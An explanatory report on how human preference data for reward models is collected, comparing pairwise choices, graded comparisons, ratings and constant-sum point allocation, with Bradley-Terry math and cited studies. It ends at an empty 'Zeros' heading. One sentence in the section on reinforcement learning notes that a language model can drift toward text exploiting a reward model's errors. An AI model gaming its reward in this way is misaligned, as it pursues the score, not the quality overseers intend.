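# Constant-sum allocation versus pairwise comparison for collecting human preference data

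## How human judgments train a reward model, and the ways to ask for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or test code, but no method that simple can determine which of two explanations is clearer or which of two poems is better. The people who judge the responses, whether paid or volunteer, are called annotators. Developers usually ask them which of two responses is better, and each answer is called a pairwise comparison.

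Psychologists and market researchers have long had another method, constant-sum allocation, in which people divide 100 points among a set of items. The points show how much better one item is as well as which is better, provided people can express that difference in numbers. Language model developers have mostly not used the method. Whether they should depends a good deal on how training uses annotators' judgments.

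### From judgments to scores

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human judgments and trains a reward model on them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In a statistical survey with the same title, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why people judge responses in the second step instead of writing them. Good written examples are expensive, qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct version to copy, and most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

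A reward model is trained on human judgments to give any response a numerical score. It stands in for the annotators, who could never read all the responses a language model produces during training. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

The awkward part is that annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator chooses one response over the other. Write rA and rB for the scores of responses A and B:

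P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and it rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Each extra point adds less because the probability cannot pass 100%.

Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and for each recorded choice the developer computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predicted the choice:

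loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second. The push on the gap is nearly three times as strong in the second case, where the choice went against the prediction. After many thousands of choices, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the choices as closely as the model allows.

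Two features of this calculation matter for the choice of format. First, the annotator's only input to the loss is which response won, so finding A slightly better has the same effect on the reward model as finding it vastly better. Second, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, so choices alone cannot fix an absolute level of quality. A reward model trained this way may rank four poor responses correctly without any sign in its scores that they are poor.

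### From scores to a changed language model

In the third step the language model writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and the language model can drift towards text that exploits its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

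average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and τ is a number that the developer picks to set how tight the leash is.

This objective has an exact solution, which shows why strength of preference matters. In that solution, the odds of the language model writing A instead of B equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/τ). With τ at 0.5, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. So a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong will still produce a different language model than one with the right gaps. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly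 on the recorded choices. They rely on the same kind of data, so they raise the same question of how to collect it.

### One prompt in five formats

In an invented example, an annotator judges four responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, and suggests freezing the loaf. Response B gives the same explanation at three times the length. Response C says only that cold does something to the starch. Response D says the fridge dries the bread out, which is mostly wrong. With 100 points to divide, the annotator gives A 50, B 30, C 15 and D 5. The table shows how the annotator might record the same opinions in each format.

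| Format | What the annotator records | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | Order | All distances; overall quality |
| Graded comparison | A slightly better than B, better than C, much better than D; B slightly better than C, better than D; C slightly better than D | Order and rough distance | Finer distances; overall quality |
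| Rating, 1 to 5 | A 4, B 4, C 3, D 1 | Overall quality and rough distance | The preference for A over B |
| Constant-sum pair, 100 points | A–B 63–37, A–C 77–23, A–D 91–9, B–C 67–33, B–D 86–14, C–D 75–25 | Order and fine distance | Overall quality |
| Constant-sum allocation over the set, 100 points | A 50, B 30, C 15, D 5 | Order and fine distance across all four | Overall quality |

A graded comparison asks which of two responses is better and by how much, usually in a handful of steps. A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, without reference to any rival. It is the only format of the five in which the annotator can report that all four answers are bad. It also produces ties: this annotator keeps 5 for something exceptional, so A and B both get a 4 and the preference between them disappears. (Survey researchers often call a 1-to-5 scale a Likert scale, and people who work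 on RLHF sometimes use that name for graded comparisons too, which causes some confusion.)

A constant-sum pair is an allocation between two items. The splits in the table assume that annotators keep the proportions of their four-way allocation, which real annotators may not do. Under this assumption, 50 against 30 becomes 63 against 37.

The meaning of a point value depends on the budget's scope, which is the set of items the points are divided among. When an annotator divides 100 points between two responses, 50 points for response A means that the annotator cannot choose between them, but in a set of four, 50 points is twice an equal share and makes A the clear favourite. A budget could also cover many prompts, so that an annotator could give many points to the comparisons that seem important and almost none to the rest. Allocations with different scopes are not directly comparable, so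 a dataset that mixes them has to record the scope of each.

Constant-sum allocations can be converted into pairwise comparisons, but the reverse is usually not possible. If a rater gives four responses 50, 30, 15 and 5 points, those scores determine six pairwise comparisons. The original scores can't be recovered from the comparisons, because 40, 30, 20 and 10 would produce the same six, and so would 94, 3, 2 and 1. The basic appeal of cardinal feedback is this extra information, which shows how much better a response is and not only that it is better. The information is useful only if the differences between the scores are meaningful.

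### What the numbers can mean

Torgerson's *Scaling*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, classifies measurement scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information. In ordinal data, only the order carries meaning, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 50, 30, 15 and 5. In interval data, the differences also carry meaning. One can add a constant to every number, giving 150, 130, 115 and 105, or change the unit, but cannot shrink some gaps and widen others. In ratio data, the ratios carry meaning too, and zero means none of the quality being measured. The only change that preserves the information is a change of unit, such as using a budget of 10 points instead of 100.

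In the bread example, a reward model fitted to the points would learn different things depending on whether the developer bases the training target on differences or ratios between them. The largest difference between neighbouring responses is the 20 points between A and B, and the smallest is the 10 points between C and D. Ratios reverse the order of the steps: A has 1.7 times the points of B, B has twice the points of C, and C has three times the points of D. The annotator's strongest preference between neighbouring responses is therefore for the concise answer over the long one if measured by differences, but for the vague answer over the false one if measured by ratios.

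Telling annotators that 60 points should mean twice as good as 30 does not establish that their answers are ratio data. Torgerson calls declaring that they are "measurement by fiat" and contrasts it with procedures that yield predictions the data could contradict. The same doubt applies to graded comparisons and ratings. "Much better" outranks "slightly better", and a 4 outranks a 3, but nothing guarantees that the steps are equal, and coding them as 1, 2, 3 assumes they are.

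Bradley-Terry scores come entirely from ordinal judgments, yet the differences between them are meaningful because the formula ties each difference to a frequency of choice. Whether that frequency reflects strength of preference is a separate dispute. The formula can also be written with ratios. If vA = exp(rA) and vB = exp(rB), the probability of choosing A is vA / (vA + vB), which is A's share of the total. Torgerson observes that two such versions always fit the data equally well, so choices alone cannot show whether people compare things by difference or by ratio.

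### Where the constant-sum method came from

Constant-sum allocation grew out of psychologists' attempts to measure sensations and opinions. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had shown how to derive a scale from choices between pairs alone, for things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings. In 1947 Milton Metfessel proposed that judges express their comparisons as numbers by dividing 100 points. In 1950 Andrew Comrey developed this into a procedure for ratio scaling, in which a judge splits the points within each pair and the researcher combines the resulting ratios into one scale. Torgerson's 1958 textbook, *Theory and Methods of Scaling*, helped to make the procedure standard. According to the later encyclopedia article, judges were originally told to make the ratio between the points match the ratio they perceived between the two items. Acoustics still uses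 this definition, and ASA Standards treats constant sum as the special case of its *method of ratio estimation* in which the numbers must add up to a set total. In market research, Hauser and Shugan (1980), in *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference*, argued that asking how strongly people prefer products could yield more information per question, which would allow a shorter survey or a more accurate model. None of these researchers had model responses in mind, which have several qualities to judge at once, unlike the loudness of a tone. An answer about bread, for example, can be accurate, long-winded and friendly.

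### What developers collect now

Pairwise data is still the norm. Liu and colleagues treat it as the typical format in their April 2026 survey and organise the whole survey around it. Lambert gives a more practical account of the various interfaces in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, drawing on experience of commissioning human data at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's early research used an eight-step comparison scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. Some interfaces use a five-step scale with a tie in the centre. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses side by side, other products collect a thumbs up or down, and image generators let the user pick from several pictures.

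Much of this variety disappears before training. According to Lambert, "almost everyone" reduces the judgments to a chosen and a rejected response for the Bradley-Terry loss and keeps any ratings separately. In the bread example, "A slightly better than B" and "A much better than D" become the same kind of record. Ratings can also be reduced to pairs. For example, a developer can create training pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, whose scores come from an AI judge rather than people, by matching a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Losses that use the grade exist, and the textbook covers one, but they are not the default.

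Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists some alternatives: single thumbs up or down, marks on particular words or passages, and written criticism. Constant-sum allocation is not on the list, although software for it exists. *Constant Sum / Points Allocation*, a documentation page for the text annotation tool Potato, describes a ready-made version with a default budget of 100 points, a running count of what remains and an optional minimum for each item. It advises against more than five to seven categories because annotators find longer lists tedious. In its examples, though, annotators divide the points among labels for a single text, such as how far an article concerns politics or sport, rather than among competing responses.

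Lambert describes data collection as the most opaque part of this stage of training and says outsiders almost never see the instructions given to annotators. Very few open models come with both human preference data and a description of how their developers collected it, so a company could be collecting point allocations without anyone outside knowing. Judging by the public evidence, though, the realistic alternative to constant-sum allocation is the graded comparison, since developers already pay for grades and then mostly delete them.

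## The case for choosing between two responses

People can say which of two responses is better more reliably than they can say how much better it is. With enough of these choices, a developer can use a statistical model to estimate the size of the differences. This is a reasonable argument for asking annotators only to choose, since on this view the model estimates the differences better than annotators do.

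### An easier question

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the attraction of pairwise data as that stating a preference is often far easier than assigning a calibrated score. To score responses out of 5, an annotator needs a standard for what earns a 4, has to apply it consistently through a day's work, and has to share it with everyone else on the project. Choosing between two responses doesn't require that standard, because the annotator only has to compare them with each other.

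Judges tend to agree more when they compare items than when they rate each one separately. In one of the best-controlled studies, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' agreement was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for ratings. They made about twelve times as many choices as ratings, but choices still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. On average, they worked faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found the same pattern with two AI judges, whose verdicts correlated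 at 0.71 when they compared each candidate response with a human one and at 0.36 when they scored the candidates separately.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) covered a wider range of tasks. Each of its seven experiments used 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to type a number for every item or to pick the larger of two items. They then turned the typed numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted the mistakes.

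| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
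| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

(The last two tasks have no correct answer, so the figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. Part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since the choosing version grouped the questions in pairs.)

These results weaken one argument for constant-sum allocation, that a developer can always convert points into choices but not choices into points. In every task, choices converted from scores contained more mistakes than direct choices. If people chose by scoring each item in their heads and comparing the scores, the conversion should not have added mistakes. An annotator who gives response A 55 points and response B 45 might have chosen B if simply asked to choose.

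It is less clear how far this carries over to model responses. The biggest differences were in tasks that asked for a number few people can judge, such as a frequency in hertz or the distance between two cities. In the two tasks most like judging responses, the taglines and the search results, choosing was better by only 2 and 5 percentage points. Comparing also gets harder as the items get longer. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, but they point out that keeping two long texts or videos in mind at once is demanding.

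For this report, a bigger gap in the evidence is that all these studies compared choosing with scoring items one at a time. Raters who split a fixed number of points between two responses also see them side by side and need no outside standard, so constant-sum allocation may well share much of the advantage.

### Working out distances from choices

Thurstone's starting point was that people contradict themselves. A judge who sees the same two handwriting specimens on different days may prefer one on Monday and the other on Thursday, because the quality the judge perceives in each specimen fluctuates around a typical value. When the two typical values are close together, small fluctuations are enough to reverse the choice. Reversals become rarer as the values get farther apart, so the rate of reversals measures the distance between them.

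Take the bread example again, and suppose that 100 judgments of A (concise and correct) against B (correct but three times as long) split 73 to 27, while 100 judgments of C (vague) against D (mostly wrong) split 95 to 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

rA − rB = log(73/27) ≈ 1.0

rC − rD = log(95/5) ≈ 2.9

So C's lead over D is about three times A's lead over B, although no annotator gave a number. The exact ratio depends slightly on the assumed distribution of perceived quality. Thurstone's formula, which assumes a bell curve, converts the same splits into gaps of 0.87 and 2.33, a ratio of 2.7.

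The method works well for close pairs and badly for distant ones. Thurstone warned that proportions of 0.55 and 0.99 are not equally reliable. In the example, two more votes for A would make the split 75 to 25 and raise the gap from 1.0 to 1.1, while two more for C would make the split 97 to 3 and raise the gap from 2.9 to 3.5. At 100 to 0 the formula gives infinity. The remedy is to add up the gaps between closer pairs. A might never lose to D, but A against B, B against C and C against D each produce some votes for the weaker response, so those three gaps can be measured and added.

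Adding up gaps also allows the kind of test that Torgerson wanted from a measurement procedure. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C should be 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time. If the observed figure is 70%, the model is wrong for these responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training on enough choices recovers the true choice probabilities if the choices fit the model. They also prove that training otherwise finds the closest set of probabilities that does fit, giving most weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often. The scores then depend partly on which pairs the developer collected.

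### When noisier scores still win

A choice carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 100 could carry more than six. The pairwise side therefore has to show that choices are not only cleaner than scores but clean enough to make up for being so thin. Shah and colleagues worked on this with Thurstone's model, comparing the smallest average error that any method of estimation could guarantee in the worst case. For scoring, the average squared error per item is

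(noise in a score) × d / n

where d is the number of items, n is the number of judgments, and the noise is a variance. For choosing, the error also falls in proportion to d/n, but with the noise in a comparison in place of the noise in a score, and with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Since both errors shrink at the same rate, collecting more data does not change which format wins. Scores can be the noisier format and still win, if the comparisons are not quiet enough to offset the factor.

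The theorem does not establish where the threshold lies. It only bounds the extra factor, and even at their closest the bounds are 0.0002 and 80.

Choices produced more accurate estimates than scores in two of three tasks with known answers. For each task, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the value of every item from those workers' answers, after rescaling the values to run from −1 to 1. For distances between cities, the estimates from choices had about half the squared error of the estimates from scores (0.17 against 0.33), even though the workers who chose never stated a distance and the workers who scored typed one in. For piano notes, choices were modestly better (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes, where workers had been almost as error-prone when choosing as when scoring, scores had slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the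 difference was far smaller than the variation between draws.

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample in both formats, on items with known answers, to see how noisy each format is. This is sensible for tasks like counting spelling mistakes, but developers usually don't have known answers for model responses.

### One judgment per pair

The worked example had 100 judgments of each pair, but preference datasets typically have one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing language models. The Arena data they describe had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 contests on average. In the data for a reward model, a response usually takes part in a single contest, so its record is 1 to 0 or 0 to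 1, which the formula turns into an infinite gap between the two scores. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that training on such records could in principle push the scores apart without limit.

In practice, this does not happen because a reward model computes scores from the text instead of keeping a separate score for each response. It converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts get similar scores. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with one concise correct answer and one padded correct answer, and an annotator has judged each pair once. If the concise answer won 730 times and the model cannot predict which 730, its best fit is to score the concise answer about 1.0 higher in every pair, as if annotators had judged roughly the same pair 1,000 times.

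Sun and colleagues prove that, with this borrowing, the estimated gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true score varies smoothly with the embedding and the pairs are not too lopsided. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated choices, where they knew the true gaps. Standard Bradley-Terry training recovered some information about the size of the gaps, but a method that also used simulated response times (people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong) recovered more.

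Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that one judgment cannot show how often a response would win if the question were repeated. They are right about a pair in isolation, and estimates that borrow from similar pairs are weakest for unusual kinds of error, which have few such pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. On unseen pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of that difference is probably because only the model trained on amounts had learned the units of the test. But the result does suggest that the gaps inferred from choices differ from the ones people would state.

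### Certainty and importance

A deeper problem, which more data would not fix, is that the Bradley-Terry model can score a minor difference in quality the same as a serious one. Whitfill and Slocum describe one pair of responses that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one, and another pair in which one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. The better response wins nearly every time in both pairs, so the model assigns both the same large gap.

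A scale built from pairwise choices uses the judges' inconsistency as its unit. It therefore measures how consistently judges prefer one response to another, and they can be perfectly consistent even when the difference matters little. A person offered £10 or £11 takes the £11 every time, just as a person offered £10 or £1,000 takes the £1,000.

The opposite failure, where an important difference looks small, is arguably worse. If most annotators overlook a wrong drug dose, the correct response may win by only 55 to 45, a gap of 0.2. The concise answer about bread beat the long one by a gap five times as large. Allocating points would help only partly, because annotators who miss the error would divide their points badly too, but those who catch it could record a split of 99 to 1 instead of a single vote.

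Groups of annotators add another ambiguity. A split of 73 to 27 could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A but wavers, or that 73 people always prefer A and 27 always prefer B. Thurstone extended the reasoning from one judge to many on the condition that the group "is not split in some curious way". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show what can happen when a group is split. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that including the information makes a response 1 unit less useful to each of 80 users and 10 units more useful to each of the other 20. It does more good than harm, by 200 units to 80, but loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan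 and colleagues prove that when annotators differ in ways not captured by the reward model's inputs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by how often they would win on average, not by their average benefit, so here it would favour leaving the information out.

### When order is enough

Supporters of pairwise comparison can accept most of this and still argue that it matters little, because some uses of a reward model need only the right order. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same result as scores of 300, 2 and 1. Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but doesn't need accurate distances between their scores.

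One test of the idea replaced the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. This method doesn't ensure that the gaps between scores match choice probabilities. Yet the classifier was generally better at picking the best of 500 responses, and Bradley-Terry was ahead only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model simulated the annotators' judgments in these experiments.

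A little evidence also comes from people judging model responses. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, annotators compared responses using five grades. The models ranked the same whether strong and weak preferences were distinguished or lumped together, although the grades helped annotators feel confident in their answers. However, this ranking compared whole models over hundreds of prompts, which gives differences in strength plenty of opportunity to average out.

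Best-of-N sampling is also the most favorable case for this argument. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the sizes of the gaps between responses as well as to their order. Sun and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, partly because repeating it across their 12,000 experimental set-ups would have taken too much computing power. Order is also not enough to decide between gambles. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the choice between an option that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre depends on how much worse the catastrophe is. A similar difficulty arises when training improves the answers to some prompts at the expense of others, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between answers to the same prompt cannot always resolve it.

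### Comparing answers to different prompts

A developer can learn which differences in quality matter more, without asking annotators for numbers, by having them compare answers to different questions. Suppose annotators see an answer to a medical question beside an answer to a history question, and choose whichever better answers its own question. They prefer a misspelled history answer to a dangerous medical one, and they find an accurate medical answer at least as good as the same history answer without the misspelling. The ranking from best to worst is then: accurate medical, correctly spelled history, misspelled history, dangerous medical. The gap between the two medical answers contains the gap between the two history answers, so it must be larger. This reasoning needs only the order of the answers, but it fails when two gaps overlap without one containing the other. The developer then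 has to infer the sizes of the gaps from how often annotators choose each answer.

Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They recommend pairing responses to different prompts because it makes annotators' work easier. When one language model writes two responses to the same prompt, they tend to be similar in quality, and annotators often get close calls wrong. Pairs drawn from different prompts have a wider spread in quality on average. Assuming that quality follows a bell curve, they calculate that an annotator who labels 67% of pairs correctly would label 78% correctly if the spread doubled.

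With 40,000 simulated judgments, reward models trained on mixed prompts picked better responses than reward models trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality and shrank when they were the best and worst of ten. Pairs drawn at random, as in ordinary data collection, resembled the similar-quality pairs more than the best-and-worst pairs.

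The simulated annotators had an unfair advantage, however, because they were reward models, which already score every response on one scale. A comparison across prompts was no harder for them than any other. The main uncertainty is whether people have such a scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explicitly assumes that they do, and defends the assumption most easily for prompts that differ by a word but not in meaning. The closest human evidence is the small study by Minni and colleagues, in which some comparisons were between captions for different images. But matching a caption to an image is the same task every time, while prompts to a language model range from sonnets to tax advice. The wording of the question also matters, because an annotator who takes "better" to mean "better made" may judge a wrong answer about chest pain no worse than a wrong answer about bread, even though the first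 could do more harm.

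## The case for dividing a fixed budget of points

Constant-sum allocation and ratings from 0 to 100 both show how much better one response is than another, but allocation also fixes the total. An annotator rating four decent answers can give each of them 90, while someone dividing 100 points can give one answer ten more only by taking ten from the others. Everyone also hands out the same total, so no annotator can be more generous overall than another. Brown (2016), in *Thurstonian Scaling of Compositional Questionnaire Data*, gives similar reasons for having people compare statements in personality tests instead of rating each one. Comparison removes habits that shift all of a person's ratings equally, such as leniency, and it weakens the halo effect, in which one good impression influences every judgment.

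Health economists have used the method to study real trade-offs. Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, review studies in which people divided donor livers among patients, or money among health programmes. Giving more to one patient or programme left less for the others. A milder version of this constraint applies to language models. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 100%, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

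### Why order alone can pick the wrong model

The main theoretical argument for cardinal feedback is a theorem by Whitfill and Slocum. They prove that no training method that relies only on data about which response is better for each prompt can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof needs only two prompts, a medical question and a history question. Suppose a developer can build either of two models that differ only in their answers to these prompts. Model 1 gives the right drug dose but misspells a name in the history answer, while Model 2 gives a dangerous dose but spells the name correctly. A hospital would choose Model 1, and a publisher of history textbooks whose readers never ask about drugs would choose Model 2. But on each prompt taken separately, both developers prefer the same answer, so annotators working for either would record the same choices. A training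 method given the same data and the same two candidate models has to return the same model both times, so it fails one of the developers. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the hospital and the publisher would agree on those as well.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that fitting a reward model to preference strengths and maximising the average reward does find the preferred model, if annotators report those strengths on one common scale and the data cover every prompt and response.

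Both results assume that the developer has a single, consistent set of preferences over models. One condition is that mixing each of two models with the same third model does not change which of the two the developer prefers. Together, the conditions imply that a model's value is the sum of its average rewards on the separate prompts. The theorem does not cover disagreement among annotators, since only the developer's preferences count.

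The theorem also leaves room for methods that usually work or come close, because it rules out only a method that works for every developer and every set of candidate models. If one candidate is better on every prompt, order is enough to identify it. But trade-offs do occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimization, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

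The theorem ignores how often annotators contradict themselves, but that information wouldn't help the hospital, because annotators would almost never contradict themselves about either the dose or the spelling. Comparing answers to different prompts could help, since the theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### What one budget should cover

A separate budget of 100 points for each prompt does not, by itself, solve the problem in the theorem. The hospital and the publisher might both split the points 95–5 on the medical question and 70–30 on the history question, because they agree on how much better one answer is than the other by the standards of each prompt. They still disagree about which prompt matters more, but their datasets are again identical, so the proof still holds.

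The algebra shows what is missing. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of rewards stand for the same preferences over models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is one positive number for the whole dataset and b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. The b(x) term is harmless, since adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no decision between models. A fresh budget per prompt, however, leaves a separate unit a(x) for every prompt, and a(x) is the importance of the prompt.

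Annotators may partly fill this gap themselves. Someone who has just split a pair 95–5 over a dangerous dose may feel that a spelling mistake deserves only 60–40. The points would then be somewhat comparable across prompts, but because of the annotator's sense of proportion rather than the budget. A developer could not tell from the numbers which annotators had that sense.

When a budget covers several prompts, annotators directly compare the value of improvements across those prompts. An annotator might see three possible improvements and divide 100 points among them: 90 for correcting a wrong dose, 7 for fixing a wrong date and 3 for fixing a misspelled name. A model that makes only the first improvement is then worth more than one that makes the other two. The annotator assigns points to the change from a worse response to a better one, rather than to individual responses.

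| One budget covers | Example | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses to one prompt | 63–37 | Strength of one preference | Importance of the prompt |
| All responses to one prompt | 50, 30, 15, 5 | Strength of preference across the set | Importance of the prompt; effect of which responses are in the set |
| Improvements on several prompts | 90, 7, 3 | Relative importance of the improvements | How one batch of prompts compares with another |

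The method in the last row is the only one that could meet the theorem's requirement, and it is the least developed. Whitfill and Slocum sketch a version in which annotators allocate a fixed budget to improvements across all prompts, but they list fixed-budget methods as future work. One obvious difficulty is scale. Nobody can divide 100 points among 25,000 comparisons, so the developer has to split the comparisons into batches, and a batch of trivial improvements then gets as many points as a batch of vital ones.

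A possible remedy is to include the same improvement in every batch as a yardstick. If the yardstick gets 10 points in one batch and 40 in another, a point in the first batch is worth four times as much as a point in the second. This works only if the ratio between the points annotators give any two improvements stays the same from batch to batch. For part of their data, Whitfill and Slocum tried a related method without a fixed total. They set the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asked for all other values relative to it.

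Older evidence suggests that the choice between the first two rows matters less. Collewet and Koster cite two works, one from psychology and one from marketing, that compared judging two items at a time with judging more than two and found no systematic differences in the answers. Neither involved model responses, which take much longer to read than a brand name.

### From points to scores

Once the points are in, the developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from them. Under the difference reading, the gap between two scores should match the gap between two point totals. For a pair of responses the loss is

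loss = (rA − rB − k × (aA − aB))²

where aA and aB are the points and k sets how much score a point is worth. With k at 0.05, the 20 points between A and B in the bread example become a target gap of 1. If the reward model currently has a gap of 0.4, training widens it, and if the gap is 1.5, training narrows it. A pairwise win never narrows a gap in this way, because the Bradley-Terry loss always rewards a larger lead for the winner. Whitfill and Slocum use this squared-error loss with amounts of money in place of points.

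Under the ratio reading, the developer first turns the scores into predicted shares with a formula called the softmax:

predicted share of A = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(rC) + exp(rD))

The loss is the cross-entropy between the annotator's shares and the predicted ones:

loss = −(sum over responses of actual share × log of predicted share)

Suppose the reward model starts with four equal scores, so that it predicts 25% for each response. The annotator's shares were 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The push on each score equals the actual share minus the predicted one: up by 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, down by 0.10 for C and 0.20 for D. The pushes stop when the two sets of shares match. At that point exp(rA)/exp(rB) equals aA/aB, and taking logarithms gives

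rA − rB = log(aA/aB)

With only two responses, the softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 63–37 split trains the reward model towards the same gap as 63 votes for A and 37 for B. A developer could feed such splits into existing training code with little change. As justification, Collewet and Koster report Hauser and Shugan's 1980 argument that if each point is a separate random choice between the two items, A's share of the points is the best estimate of the probability of choosing A. This assumption is convenient but plainly unrealistic, because one annotator's points are not independent of each other.

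The table puts numbers on the disagreement between the two readings in the bread example.

| Step | Gap in points | Part of the whole distance from A to D | Log of the ratio | Part of the whole distance from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) over B (long) | 20 | 44% | 0.51 | 22% |
| B (long) over C (vague) | 15 | 33% | 0.69 | 30% |
| C (vague) over D (mostly wrong) | 10 | 22% | 1.10 | 48% |

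If we choose k so that A and D are equally far apart under both readings, and set the leash τ to 0.5, training on differences multiplies the language model's odds of writing A instead of B by about 8, and its odds of writing C instead of D by about 3. With training on ratios, these factors are about 3 and 9. So the model learns mainly to be concise when trained on differences, and mainly to avoid the false answer when trained on ratios.

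The readings can also rank two models differently. Suppose one model always writes B, and another writes A and C half the time each. The second model is better by differences, because its responses average 32.5 points against 30 for the first. The first is better by ratios, because the loss from B to C is 0.69 and the gain from B to A is only 0.51.

Collewet and Koster work out how an annotator would have to behave for each reading to hold. An annotator who only wanted to put points where they were worth most would give all 100 to the best response. Spreading them makes sense only if concentrating them carries some penalty. If that penalty grows with the square of the points, the best division makes gaps in points equal to gaps in value. If the annotator instead likes variety, measured by entropy, the best division follows the softmax. Other studies get the softmax by asking people how likely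 they would be to choose each option, given that they don't yet know everything relevant about it. All three accounts are coherent, so a developer cannot choose between the readings on mathematical grounds.

### Zeros

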